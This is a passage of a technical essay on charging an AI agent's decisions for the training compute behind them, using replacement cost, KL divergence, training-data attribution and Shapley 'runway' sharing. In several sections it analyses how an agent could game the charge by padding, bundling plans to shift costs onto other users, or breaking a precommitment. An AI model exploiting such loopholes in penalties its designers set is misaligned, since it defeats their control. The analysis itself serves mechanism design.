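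This is consistent so far, because a single plan could be to avoid training for the hard decisions but to make those decisions if the training has already happened. A conflict arises when the developer's choice of T depends on what the agent will do later.

Suppose the developer profits from hard decisions, doesn't bear the penalty, and will train fully if the agent is going to make them. Before training, the agent would do best to promise to decline every hard decision, since the developer would then stop at 100,000 units. But once full training is done, the agent would lose 500,000 by keeping the promise and save nothing, so it would break the promise. A developer who foresees this trains fully from the start. The agent ends up 400,000 worse off, by its own accounting, than if it could have bound itself to the promise.

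Economists call this time inconsistency, and patents are an example. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it would spread the benefits faster. But inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent, so the law promises patent protection in advance and enforces it afterward.

The advice to treat buying servers and assigning jobs as separate decisions has a limit. Bashir, Gohil and colleagues take the set of servers as given, which is accurate for a scheduler working from second to second. But if the purchasing team looks at which servers the scheduler keeps busy before ordering new ones, job assignments influence purchases, and a rule that is best for today's jobs can lead to worse purchases.

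For an effort penalty, the designers can make the commitment for the agent by setting the charges before training and not changing them afterward. If each hard decision carried a charge of 9,000, the agent would decline those worth 5,000 even after full training, and a developer who knew this would have no reason to train for them. If the developer trained fully anyway, the agent would give up 500,000 in value without saving any computation, and the charges would leave 900,000 units of the training uncovered.

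## How much of a particular decision is owed to training?

Charging 9,000 units for each hard decision assumes that the designers know which decisions are hard. The running example stipulates this, but for a real policy, someone would have to estimate how much of each decision came from training. They could ask how much computation a less-trained policy would need to do equally well. Or they could measure how far training moved the policy's choice, and trace that movement back to particular stages of training. Researchers developed these measurements for other purposes, and the charges below extend their work.

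### Replacing training with run-time compute

The replacement cost of a decision is the extra run-time compute that a less-trained policy would need to reach an equally good one. Take the trade-off T × r = 1,000,000,000 from the previous section. The fully trained policy has 1,000,000 units of training and uses 1,000 per decision. A policy with 10,000 units of training would need 100,000 per decision, so the charge is

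100,000 − 1,000 = 99,000.

Over 1,000 decisions, the charges total 99 million units, or 99 times T. They depend heavily on which less-trained policy serves as the baseline.

| Training of the baseline | Run-time compute it needs | Charge per decision | Total for 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 99,000 | 99 × T |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9 × T |
| 500,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | T |
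| 900,000 | 1,111 | 111 | 0.11 × T |

With a baseline that has half the training, the charges for 1,000 decisions happen to add up to T, but the charges for 2,000 would add up to twice T. As the baseline approaches no training, the charge grows without limit.

Every decision gets the same charge here because the formula assumes the same trade-off for all of them, but in practice the trade-off varies between decisions. If a policy with 100,000 units of training makes the 900 easy decisions just as well, their replacement cost at that baseline is zero, and only the hard decisions carry a charge. An average over uses would charge easy and hard decisions equally.

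### Measured exchange rates

The cleanest measurements come from board games. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The networks learned by playing against themselves with the help of a tree search. Jones then varied the run-time search from 1 to 512 positions per move. On a 9×9 board, a network with ten times more training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the run-time compute to play equally well. This trade-off ends when the search is down to one position per move, because the network has to run at least once.

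At that rate, a network with a hundredth of the training needs 15 × 15 = 225 times the run-time compute. Jones was surprised that one kind of compute could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that a search at run time only has to deal with the current position, while training has to prepare for every position that might arise. This also explains why the run-time compute needed to replace training can add up to far more than T across many decisions, since the search would repeat for each position work that training does once for all of them.

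Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, extended the Hex experiment and found that the exchange rate between training and search compute depends on the player's strength. Weak players could trade a factor of 10 in training for a factor of about 40 in search. For strong players, a factor of 40 in training was worth only about 13 in search, and at perfect play no further trade was possible. For most language tasks, they expected that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 would require 10 to 100 times more run-time compute. Most techniques they studied worked only over a factor of 10 to 100, so a baseline with a hundredth of the training is near the limit of what anyone has measured.

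Those estimates predate reasoning models such as Olmo 3's Think variant. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published results for models with different amounts of training. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. The paper describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but its token counts give a factor of 14. Both factors fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson expected.

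Token counts probably overstate the compute needed for the replacement, because a model with less training is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. Villalobos and Atkinson give a rule of thumb that the compute needed to run a model once grows with the square root of its training compute. If that held here, each token from the less-trained models would take about 3.2 times less compute, and the replacement would take about 4.5 times as much compute. The training figures for most closed models are also estimates.

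The rate also varies between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model had about nine times as much training. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more.

Reinforcement learning seems to trade off against run-time compute at a different rate than earlier training does. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more run-time compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. At that rate, a model with a hundredth of the reinforcement learning would need only ten times the run-time compute to perform as well. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost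 burden?* (2026) advises caution about this figure. Ord's core estimate compares two charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model without numbers on the compute axes, and better training methods could change the slope considerably.

Applied to the running example, these rates give very different charges for the same policy.

| Source of the rate | Increase in run-time compute with a hundredth of the training | Charge per decision |
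|---|---|---|
| Running example | 100 times | 99,000 |
| Jones, Hex | 225 times | 224,000 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, tasks that divide into steps | 100 to 1,000 times | 99,000 to 999,000 |
| Ord, reinforcement learning only | 10 times | 9,000 |

The rates also change over time. Epoch AI reports that reaching a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. If designers kept updating the baseline, the charge on an unchanged policy could fall from one year to the next.

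To tell decisions apart, the designers have to measure the replacement cost of each one instead of applying a single exchange rate everywhere. If they applied the Hex rate everywhere, a decision that uses r units would carry a charge of 224 × r. That is another run-time penalty, like the charge by processor time, but with a larger coefficient.

### Sampling the base model many times

The simplest replacement for a language model is an earlier version of it, asked repeatedly. Developers often make a reasoning model by training a base model with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the base model could match the reasoning model if it had more attempts. The paper measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers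 is correct.

The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' lead. In one test, the team read the base model's answers to the hardest problems it had solved, and 24 of the 25 problems had at least one answer with correct reasoning.

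Suppose the trained model solves a problem on its first attempt, while the base model needs 50 attempts on average. Reinforcement learning doesn't change the size of the network, so answers of equal length take both models the same compute. If each answer takes 1,000 units, replacing the training on this problem takes 49 extra attempts, or 49,000 units of compute.

This calculation leaves out the work of recognizing the correct answer. Pass@k counts a problem as solved even if 127 of 128 answers are wrong. Automatic tests can find a correct program, but most decisions have no such test. Villalobos and Atkinson studied programming problems where a model could generate many solutions but submit only ten. Extra sampling replaced a factor of about 10 in training compute, using 28 times the run-time compute, and sampling beyond that didn't help. They estimated that sampling could replace a factor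 of 1,000 if any number of solutions could be tested, though this relies on extrapolation.

Some decisions may have no replacement. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes ordinary reinforcement learning's tendency to stay within the base model's limits to the fact that a problem the model never solves provides no successful attempt to learn from. It argues that training can move the limit if it leads up to hard problems through easier ones. Epoch AI goes further, arguing that reinforcement learning has already made tasks possible that earlier models could not do with any amount of run-time compute. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, can also add new ways of reasoning. If a decision depends on such training, its replacement cost is infinite, and the designers would have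 to cap it at an arbitrary figure.

Yue and colleagues found problems that the base model could solve but the trained model could not. If the base model reaches an equally good decision with less computation, the replacement cost is negative.

### Logical depth

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, an idealized measure related to replacement cost that needs no less-trained policy as a baseline. The logical depth of a string of symbols is the running time of the fastest program that prints it and is at most s bits longer than the shortest program that does. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million random digits are also shallow, because the shortest program just contains the digits and copies them out. A deep string has a short description but takes a long time to produce from it.

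Logical depth is measured only over near-shortest programs, so it would include the computation used to produce a network's weights. The Hex networks learned entirely from self-play, so a short program could rerun their training. A program containing the finished weights would be much longer. A long record of such a network's moves would therefore be deep, unless another short program could produce the same moves faster.

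However, logical depth cannot serve as a charge. It cannot be computed in general, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every string. It also makes almost every individual move shallow, however much training went into choosing it, because a program can print one Hex move outright using a few extra bits.

### Distance from a reference policy

A more practical approach compares the policy's choice with that of a reference policy, such as the same network before some part of its training. If π(a) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and π₀(a) is the probability that the reference takes it, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

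KL = the sum, over all actions a, of π(a) × ln(π(a) / π₀(a)).

The KL divergence between the trained policy π and the reference policy π₀ is measured in nats. It is zero if the two policies have the same probabilities. If the trained policy always takes an action that the reference takes half the time, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the reference takes that action once in a thousand times, it is 6.9 nats. The designers can also use the log ratio of the action taken, ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), whose average over the trained policy's actions is the KL divergence.

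Many decisions consist of several steps, such as the tokens of an answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so

KL for the whole answer = the expected sum of the KL at each step,

where the expectation runs over answers the policy itself writes. This makes it possible to see where in an answer training made a difference. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured a close relative of KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, at each token before and after reinforcement learning. Often more than 80% of positions, and in some cases over 98%, hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, spread its changes much more widely. If 980 tokens of a 1,000-token answer are unchanged and the other 20 average 0.15 nats each, the whole answer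 is 3 nats from the reference.

### From nats to samples

A charge for training needs to be in units of compute, not nats. Best-of-n sampling provides a conversion. Someone draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. To find how far this moves the choice, give each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, where u is the share of the reference's answers that score lower. A single answer has a uniformly distributed rank. The best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so its divergence from the reference is

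∫ from 0 to 1 of nuⁿ⁻¹ × ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Setting this equal to 3 nats gives n of about 54. If the reference uses 1,000 units of compute per answer, 54 answers take 54,000, which is 53,000 more than one answer. We can therefore use KL to estimate the extra compute needed to replace training, without drawing the samples.

Many papers used this formula as an exact result. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that no two answers share a rank, which fails when there are few possible answers. In the paper's example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 scores higher. Sampling more often makes a 1 almost certain, but the divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. Reaching 3 nats therefore requires at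 least 54 samples in general, and in this example no number of samples is enough.

The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so unlikely that the same one rarely appears twice among the samples. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. With 54 samples and a δ of one in a million, the error is less than 0.006 nats. Long texts often meet the condition that every answer is unlikely, but a choice among thirty chess moves does not. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same upper bound under more general conditions.

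An agent charged by the sample could also lower its charge tenfold by splitting one decision into two. Two separate decisions of 3 nats each correspond to 54 samples each, or 108 in total. Presented as one decision, they are 6 nats, or about 1,096 samples, because the reference would have to get both parts right in the same attempt. Charging per nat removes this loophole, since the total is 6 nats either way.

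### What a price per nat does to the trained player

With a flat charge, the trained player at the ticket machine either bought a misprint every time or did not play. A price per nat makes her choose differently. Suppose she can read the number in every slot, and the reference is a player who picks a slot at random. Beirami and colleagues give the general solution for maximizing a score minus β times the KL divergence, which is to choose each option with probability proportional to π₀ × e^(score/β), where π₀ is the option's probability under the reference and β is the price per nat. At a price of 0.1 per nat, she cashes in a ticket worth 0.90 on average, and the chance that it is a misprint is 9.5%. At 0.5 per nat, the average falls to 0.66 and the chance of a misprint to 2.3%.

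KL measures the effect of training, not the computation used for it. Two policies that end up with the same probabilities get the same charge, even if one took ten times as much training. A charge on KL therefore ignores failed or wasted training, which seems right for a penalty on optimization. But it also counts changes unrelated to seeking a high score. For example, a model trained to answer in Welsh would be far from its reference on every question, even if its answers were modest.

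The charge for a decision depends heavily on which reference the trained model is compared with. If the reference is the base model, the charge covers only later training, and copying a flaw that the base model already exploits adds nothing to it. An untrained network as the reference makes the charge cover all of training, but most of that charge is for learning to produce language at all. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens picks almost at random, so each token that the trained model is sure of adds about 11.5 nats.

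### Which stages of training made the difference?

An untrained reference is more informative when its distance from the trained policy can be divided among the stages of training. Let the loss on a decision be −ln of the probability the network gives to the action eventually taken. As training makes that action more likely, the loss falls by a total of ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), the same log ratio as before.

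Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, track this kind of fall step by step. If w₀ stands for the network's initial parameters and w_m for its parameters after m steps, then

loss(w₀) − loss(w_m) = the sum, over all steps t, of loss(w_t) − loss(w_t+1).

All the intermediate terms cancel, so the contributions of the steps add up exactly to the total. Their method, TracIn, assigns each step's contribution to the training example used in that step. To avoid calculating the loss after every step, TracIn approximates each contribution by

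step size × (gradient for the decision · gradient for the training example).

A gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters raises a loss fastest. If the gradients for a training example and a decision point in similar directions, training on the example also lowers the loss on the decision. In practice, Pruthi and colleagues compare the gradients only at checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

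TracIn assigns improvement, not compute, but a small extension turns one into the other. Divide the compute of each training stage among the decisions in proportion to how much that stage reduced their losses. Suppose the developer in the running example saved a checkpoint after 100,000 units and finds these losses:

| | Before training | After 100,000 units | After 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
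| Each of 900 easy decisions | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of 100 hard decisions | 5 | 4.5 | 1 |

The early stage reduced the losses by 900 × 4 + 100 × 0.5 = 3,650 nats, so its 100,000 units come to about 27 per nat. The late stage reduced them by 100 × 3.5 = 350 nats, so its 900,000 units come to about 2,571 per nat. An easy decision is therefore charged about 110 units and a hard one about 9,014, and the charges for all the decisions add up to T.

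### Training that made a decision worse

Training can also raise the loss on a decision. Pruthi and colleagues call training examples that do this "opponents". Suppose the late stage raised the loss on each easy decision by 0.2 nats. The net reduction in that stage falls from 350 to 170 nats, so the compute charged per nat more than doubles. Each hard decision is now charged about 18,500 units, and each easy decision about −950. An agent could therefore lower its total charge without limit by making easy decisions. If the loss on each easy decision had risen by about 0.39 nats, the increases and reductions in loss would cancel, and the charges would be undefined.

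The designers could count every increase in loss as zero. The late stage would then be charged entirely to the hard decisions, as before, and the total would still be T. But if a stage improved no decision, its compute would remain uncharged, and the designers would have to either spread it over the other stages or drop it.

### Dividing a step among its examples

The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls TracIn's ideal form unrealistic because it uses one example per step, while real training uses a whole batch. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) use the Shapley value to divide each step's improvement among the examples in the batch. Because one step changes the network only slightly, they can calculate this value with a formula instead of averaging over every order in which the examples could join. A more detailed version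 also accounts for interactions between examples, so that near-copies share the credit. The scores add up to the total fall in loss, apart from approximation error.

Scores for individual examples are useful when some examples require more compute than others. A 10,000-token training answer written by a model takes far more compute than a paragraph copied from a website. With these scores, a decision could be assigned more of the compute used for the examples that shaped it.

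Wang and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model. The simpler version took hardly longer than ordinary training, and the more detailed one took about twice as long. Around 16% of the training texts had negative scores. When they removed these texts and retrained, the model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss, so the scores had evidently identified texts that slowed training.

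### How reliable are the estimates?

The approximations work well when the steps are small. Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual change in loss for a 240,000-parameter network that recognizes handwritten digits. Wang and colleagues report errors on GPT-2 generally below 10% for their simpler approximation and below 4% for the more detailed one.

The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, is a bigger problem. The formulas of Wang and colleagues assume plain gradient descent, but most developers use Adam, which rescales each change according to earlier gradients. Wang and colleagues considered plain gradient descent an effective stand-in for Adam. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) disputes this, reporting that scores based on plain gradient descent correlated only about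 0.11 with the true contributions under Adam, although it gives 0.74 for another comparison. Its corrected method reached more than 0.99 and kept about 95% of normal training speed. The paper also reports that the values of the same examples were almost uncorrelated between the two optimizers. An example's share of a decision therefore applies only to a particular training run.

These methods are also limited because they calculate scores during training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the case being explained must therefore be available from the start, but a deployed policy makes most of its decisions after training. Wang and colleagues suggest using saved checkpoints for such cases, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

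Charging whole stages of training avoids most of these problems. The developer can run each checkpoint on the decision and compare the losses, without gradients or assumptions about the optimizer. The result is exact for the stages between checkpoints, but it doesn't separate the effects of individual examples.

Even with exact losses, a stage gets credit only for the improvement that appears during it. In the GPT-2 experiment, general web pages helped with a mathematical text only at the very beginning, and papers from a scientific archive accounted for most of the improvement later. Wang and colleagues suggest that general text teaches the basics of language early on. Later learning may depend on those basics, but dividing credit by stage leaves out that contribution.

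### Knowing the charge and avoiding it

An agent can find its KL charge before acting by running the reference policy on the same situation. If the two networks are the same size, this roughly doubles the run-time compute. Finding the replacement cost means running the less-trained policy until it does as well as the trained one. In the running example, this takes 100,000 units of compute for a decision that itself uses 1,000. Tracing takes one run per checkpoint, so 20 checkpoints would multiply the compute per decision by about 21.

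Padding does not change a replacement cost or a price per nat, because neither depends on the number of decisions. It can lower traced charges somewhat. Adding 9,000 easy decisions to the running example lowers the charge for the early stage, but each hard decision still carries about 9,001 units, compared with 100 under an equal split. To lower the charge for the late stage, the agent would have to add decisions that also benefited from that stage. Another 100 hard decisions would halve it.

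| Test | Replacement cost | Price per nat of KL | Tracing by stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up to T | No | No | Yes, if recalculated over all decisions |
| Differs between actions | Yes, if measured for each | Yes | Yes |
| Known before acting | Only after a costly search | Yes | Only if prices are fixed in advance |
| Resists padding and bundling | Yes, but splitting a plan can lower it | Yes | Mostly; extra hard decisions dilute it |
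| Can be computed | Sometimes, at great cost | Yes, with one extra run | Yes, if checkpoints exist |

Traced charges add up to T only when the developer knows every decision the policy will make. Before deployment, the developer could use a sample of expected decisions to set fixed rates of 27 units per nat for the early stage and 2,571 for the late one. The agent could then calculate each charge in advance, and adding decisions would no longer lower the rates. If the agent declined all 100 hard decisions, its total charge would fall from 1,000,000 units to about 98,600, and the other 901,400 units of training would not be charged to any decision.

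## What does the Shapley value charge each decision?

The leave-one-out charge was zero for every decision because it compares only two sets, all the decisions and all but one. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, makes the same comparison for smaller sets as well. Imagine the decisions joining one at a time, and let each one carry the training that has to be added when it joins. Do this for every possible order and average the results. If V(S) is again the least training that a set S of decisions needs, the charge for decision i is

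the average, over all orders, of V(the decisions before i, plus i) − V(the decisions before i).

### Three decisions in six orders

In this example, a policy makes only three decisions. A needs 300,000 units of training, B needs 500,000 and C needs 1,000,000. A policy trained enough to make one of them can also make any decision that needs less. The table lists what each decision adds, in thousands of units.

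| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| A, C, B | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Average | 100 | 200 | 700 |

In the order A, C, B, for example, A adds 300,000 units and C adds the remaining 700,000. B then adds nothing because it needs less training than C. The averages over all orders add up to 1,000,000 units. Leave-one-out charges use only the orders in which a decision joins last, so they would be zero for A and B and 500,000 for C.

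*Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) lists four axioms for dividing a cost, and the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all of them:

- *Balance.* The charges add up to the cost of serving everyone.
- *Symmetry.* Two decisions that are interchangeable, in that they add the same amount to any group, carry the same charge.
- *Zero element.* A decision that adds nothing to any group carries no charge.
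- *Additivity.* If the cost is the sum of two costs, such as early training and later reinforcement learning, each decision's charge is the sum of its charges for the two.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* uses only three axioms, because its first covers both balance and the zero element. Additivity makes the answer for one training run depend on the answers for other, imaginary runs. This may seem suspicious, but the imaginary runs can all be built from the real one. Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the axioms still allow only one answer when they apply just to sums and differences of the case at hand and its restrictions to smaller groups.

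### The cost of a group

The axioms determine the charges only after someone has specified V. Here are three ways to specify it for the running example, where 900 decisions are easy, 100 are hard and T is 1,000,000.

| Training that a group of decisions needs | Each easy decision | Each hard decision |
|---|---|---|
| All of T, whatever is in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| As much as its hardest decision needs | 100 | 9,100 |
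| None, because training is over | 0 | 0 |

The first row describes a developer who can train the full policy or nothing. Whichever decision joins first adds all of T, and the others add nothing. Each decision comes first in one of every thousand orders, so each is charged T/1,000, the average. The last row repeats the sunk-cost argument. All three rows satisfy the four axioms, so the axioms cannot settle whether a hard decision should be charged 9,100 units, 1,000 or none.

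The middle row is the most useful for a penalty because it distinguishes hard decisions from easy ones. It is also easy to calculate, using a known result about how to share the cost of an airport runway among the aircraft that use it.

### The runway problem

When several airlines share a runway, one long enough for the largest plane also serves every smaller one, so the cost for any group of planes is the cost for its largest member. *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (Littlechild and Owen, 1973) showed that in such cases the Shapley value divides the cost of each section of the runway equally among the planes that need it, a rule already proposed for landing charges. *Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson, 2014) remarks that people who meet the problem for the first time often come up with this rule, and that it is standard for sharing the cost of irrigation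 ditches.

For a policy, the runway is the training run. Arrange n decisions by the training they need, from t₁ for the easiest to tₙ for the hardest. The charge for decision i is then

t₁/n + (t₂ − t₁)/(n − 1) + … + (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)/(n − i + 1).

In the running example, all 1,000 decisions need the first 100,000 units, so the Shapley value charges each decision 100. Only the 100 hard decisions need the other 900,000, so it charges each of those another 9,000.

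This rule follows from the axioms. Because of additivity, we can divide each section of training separately. An easy decision never adds anything to the section between 100,000 and 1,000,000 units, so it gets no share of that section. The hard decisions are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and by balance those shares add up to 900,000 units.

The general definition requires V for every possible group of decisions, but the runway rule requires only 1,000 numbers, one for each decision.

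The needs can also branch instead of forming a single line, as when developers build a coding model and a medical model on the same base. The Shapley value then divides the compute for each branch equally among the decisions that use it. The attributional split of Olmo 3's GPU-hours between Think and Instruct was already a Shapley value of this kind.

The balance axiom makes the charges add up to the compute the policy's decisions needed, which can be less than T. If the agent makes only the 900 easy decisions, their charges total 100,000 units. This gives up completeness, but even an agent that counts its lifetime total can then reduce that total by not making some decisions.

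Such an agent, though, makes either all of the hard decisions or none, because the first raises its lifetime charge by 900,000 and the others add nothing. If each is worth 5,000, as before, the agent declines all 100, but it would make all of them if 200 were on offer, because together they would be worth 1,000,000. How the Shapley value divides the total matters only to an agent that weighs its decisions separately.

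### Padding and bundling

If every decision is charged the average, adding 9,000 easy decisions cuts the charge to a tenth. Under the Shapley value, adding them barely lowers the charge for hard decisions, because the easy ones share only the first 100,000 units of compute.

| What the agent does | Each easy decision | Each hard decision |
|---|---|---|
| Makes 900 easy and 100 hard decisions | 100 | 9,100 |
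| Adds 9,000 easy ones | 10 | 9,010 |
| Adds 100 hard ones | 91 | 4,591 |
| Presents ten of the hard ones as a single plan | 101 | 9,991 |

A hard decision still carries at least 9,000 units, however many easy decisions the agent adds. Adding hard decisions lowers that charge further, even if they are useless, such as solving difficult puzzles that nobody has asked about. If the agent has the policy to itself, its total stays at 1,000,000 units, so this padding helps only against a limit on the charge per decision. If it shares the policy with other agents, the padding raises its total. An agent that makes 10 of the 100 hard decisions carries 90,000 of the last 900,000 units. Once it adds 100 pointless hard decisions, it makes 110 out of 200 and carries 495,000.

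Bundling is the more serious weakness. Ten hard decisions are charged 91,000 units separately but about 9,991 as one plan. The difference of about 81,000 falls on the other decisions, nearly all of it on the 90 remaining hard ones, so an agent can shift most of its charge to other users of the policy. This works only if some agents bundle more than others. The runway rule has a property Thomson calls replication invariance: replacing every participant with the same number of copies leaves each type's total unchanged. If every user grouped hard decisions into plans of ten and easy decisions into plans of ten, the hard plans together would be charged the same 910,000 units as before.

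Economists have mostly studied the reverse trick, splitting, because they usually divide payments instead of charges. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* gives an example with two suppliers whose data is worth 1 together and nothing apart. The Shapley value pays each of them a half. If one supplier registers two parts of its data under separate names, and the data is worth something only when all three parts are present, each name gets a third and that supplier gets two thirds. The paper concludes that no scheme can pay exact Shapley values to registered names and also remove every gain from splitting. In general, when one of n such suppliers splits into k, its payment grows by a factor of

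nk / (n + k − 1).

When participants divide a charge equally, merging k of them into one reduces their combined share. The bundle in the table merges k = 10 hard decisions into one participant, which reduces the number of hard participants from 100 to n = 91. The ten decisions' share of the last 900,000 units therefore falls from 90,000 to 9,890, a factor of kn/100 = 9.1.

*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) finds that splitting a block of votes in two can raise its measured power by a factor of at most 2n/(n + 1), which is the same formula with k = 2, but can also lower it. The direction can differ even within one type of problem. *Mechanism Design in Max-Flows* (2025) divides the value of a network among the owners of its links. In one of its examples, an owner gains by splitting a link, going from 1/30 of a unit to 2/42. In another, two owners gain by merging, going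 from a joint 2/6 to 1/2. Whether the Shapley value rewards splitting or merging therefore depends on V, and the runway form rewards merging.

*On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs* considers a server that runs the shortest jobs first and can measure a job's length but not identify its owner. It proves that no system of fees can prevent both profitable merging and profitable splitting. Moulin (2008), in *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness*, gets around a similar difficulty with a lottery. The server draws the job it will run last, with probabilities proportional to length, and then repeats the draw among the remaining jobs. Users who care only about their expected wait gain nothing by splitting or merging.

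Weighting decisions by size can also remedy bundling. Thomson describes a weighted runway rule, which divides each section in proportion to weights instead of equally. If a plan of ten moves has a weight of ten, its share is again 91,000 units. If the weight is the number of moves, the agent might just redefine a move. Run-time compute is a safer weight because it adds up to the same amount however the agent packages its work.

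Weighting the average charge by run-time compute turned it into a run-time penalty with a larger coefficient. Weighting the Shapley charge the same way gives two coefficients, one for easy decisions and one for hard ones. Suppose every decision uses 250 units at run time, so the 1,000 decisions use 250,000 and the hard ones account for 25,000 of that. The first section then adds 100,000/250,000 = 0.4 units of charge for each unit of run-time compute, and the second adds 900,000/25,000 = 36 more for hard decisions only. The total penalty per unit of run-time compute is 1.4λ for an easy decision and 37.4λ for a hard one. This preserves the distinction between easy and hard decisions, but among the hard ones, those that use the least run-time compute again get the smallest charge, and they may be the ones whose answers training put into the network's weights.

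A weighted rule gives up symmetry, since two decisions with the same needs can carry different charges. Another option is to keep the Shapley value and change what it divides. *Non-monetary fair scheduling* (2013) uses the Shapley value to share processors among organizations. It argues for a performance measure that gives them no reason to split, merge or delay their jobs, and finds that essentially only one measure does this.

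### Dividing the energy of a batch

For language-model requests, researchers have been able to check a simple Shapley formula against measurements. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* presents a method called StepSplit, which divides the energy of running a model, not of training it. A server handles many requests together in steps, and at each step it reads the model's weights from memory once for all of them. This shared energy, a, is nearly the same however many requests take part (for ordinary dense models), and each request adds some energy of its own. If eᵢ is request i's own energy and mₖ is the number of requests in step k, the charge is

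eᵢ + the sum, over the steps that request i takes part in, of a/mₖ.

Suppose a is 2 joules (J), and two requests start together, one lasting two steps and the other five. Under the runway rule, with steps in place of sections, they split the common energy of the first two steps equally, and the longer request is charged for all the common energy of the last three. Their shares are 2 J and 8 J.

Splitting a batch's energy by tokens, as many providers do for billing, gives very different results from the Shapley value. In one measured batch of eight requests, one request had 4,157 input tokens and 124 output tokens. A split that weights tokens as commercial price lists do charged it 356.3 J, while its Shapley share was 126.8 J. Shared energy made up 83.7% of the batch's total, and this request took part in 124 of the 413 steps.

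To test the formula, the team ran 529,513 measurements on seven models and three generations of GPU. They calculated the Shapley value exactly for groups of eight and estimated it from a sample of orders for larger groups. The error below is the sum of the differences between a method's charges and the Shapley values, as a share of the batch's energy.

| | StepSplit | Splitting by tokens |
|---|---|---|
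| Requests that all start together, batches of 8 to 256 | 0.4–4.3% | 13.4–61.3% |
| Requests that arrive over time, groups of 8 to 128 | 0.5–6.4% | 20.6–71.7% |

The largest errors in the first row come from batches of 64 or more, where the sampled Shapley values are uncertain by 1.4% to 4.1%, so StepSplit's true errors may be smaller. When requests arrive over time, removing one changes which of the others run together. In that case, the formula alone was off by as much as 17.9%, and StepSplit corrects it by replaying the server's schedule on an ordinary processor.

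A request's share also depends on which other requests are served with it. The team served the same 32 requests alone and then in a batch of 256, where their shares fell to between 29% and 86% of their earlier values. Similarly, the charge to each hard decision falls when more hard decisions share the last section of training.

These results support the runway rule for energy because the team could remove requests and measure how much energy the rest used. *FaasMeter* (Rehman, Fuerst and Sharma, 2024) checks its division of a server's energy among small cloud programs similarly, by running nearly identical workloads and measuring the difference. For a policy, the equivalent is to train again for a smaller set of decisions. A developer could do this at small scale to test whether a group of decisions needs only as much training as its hardest member.

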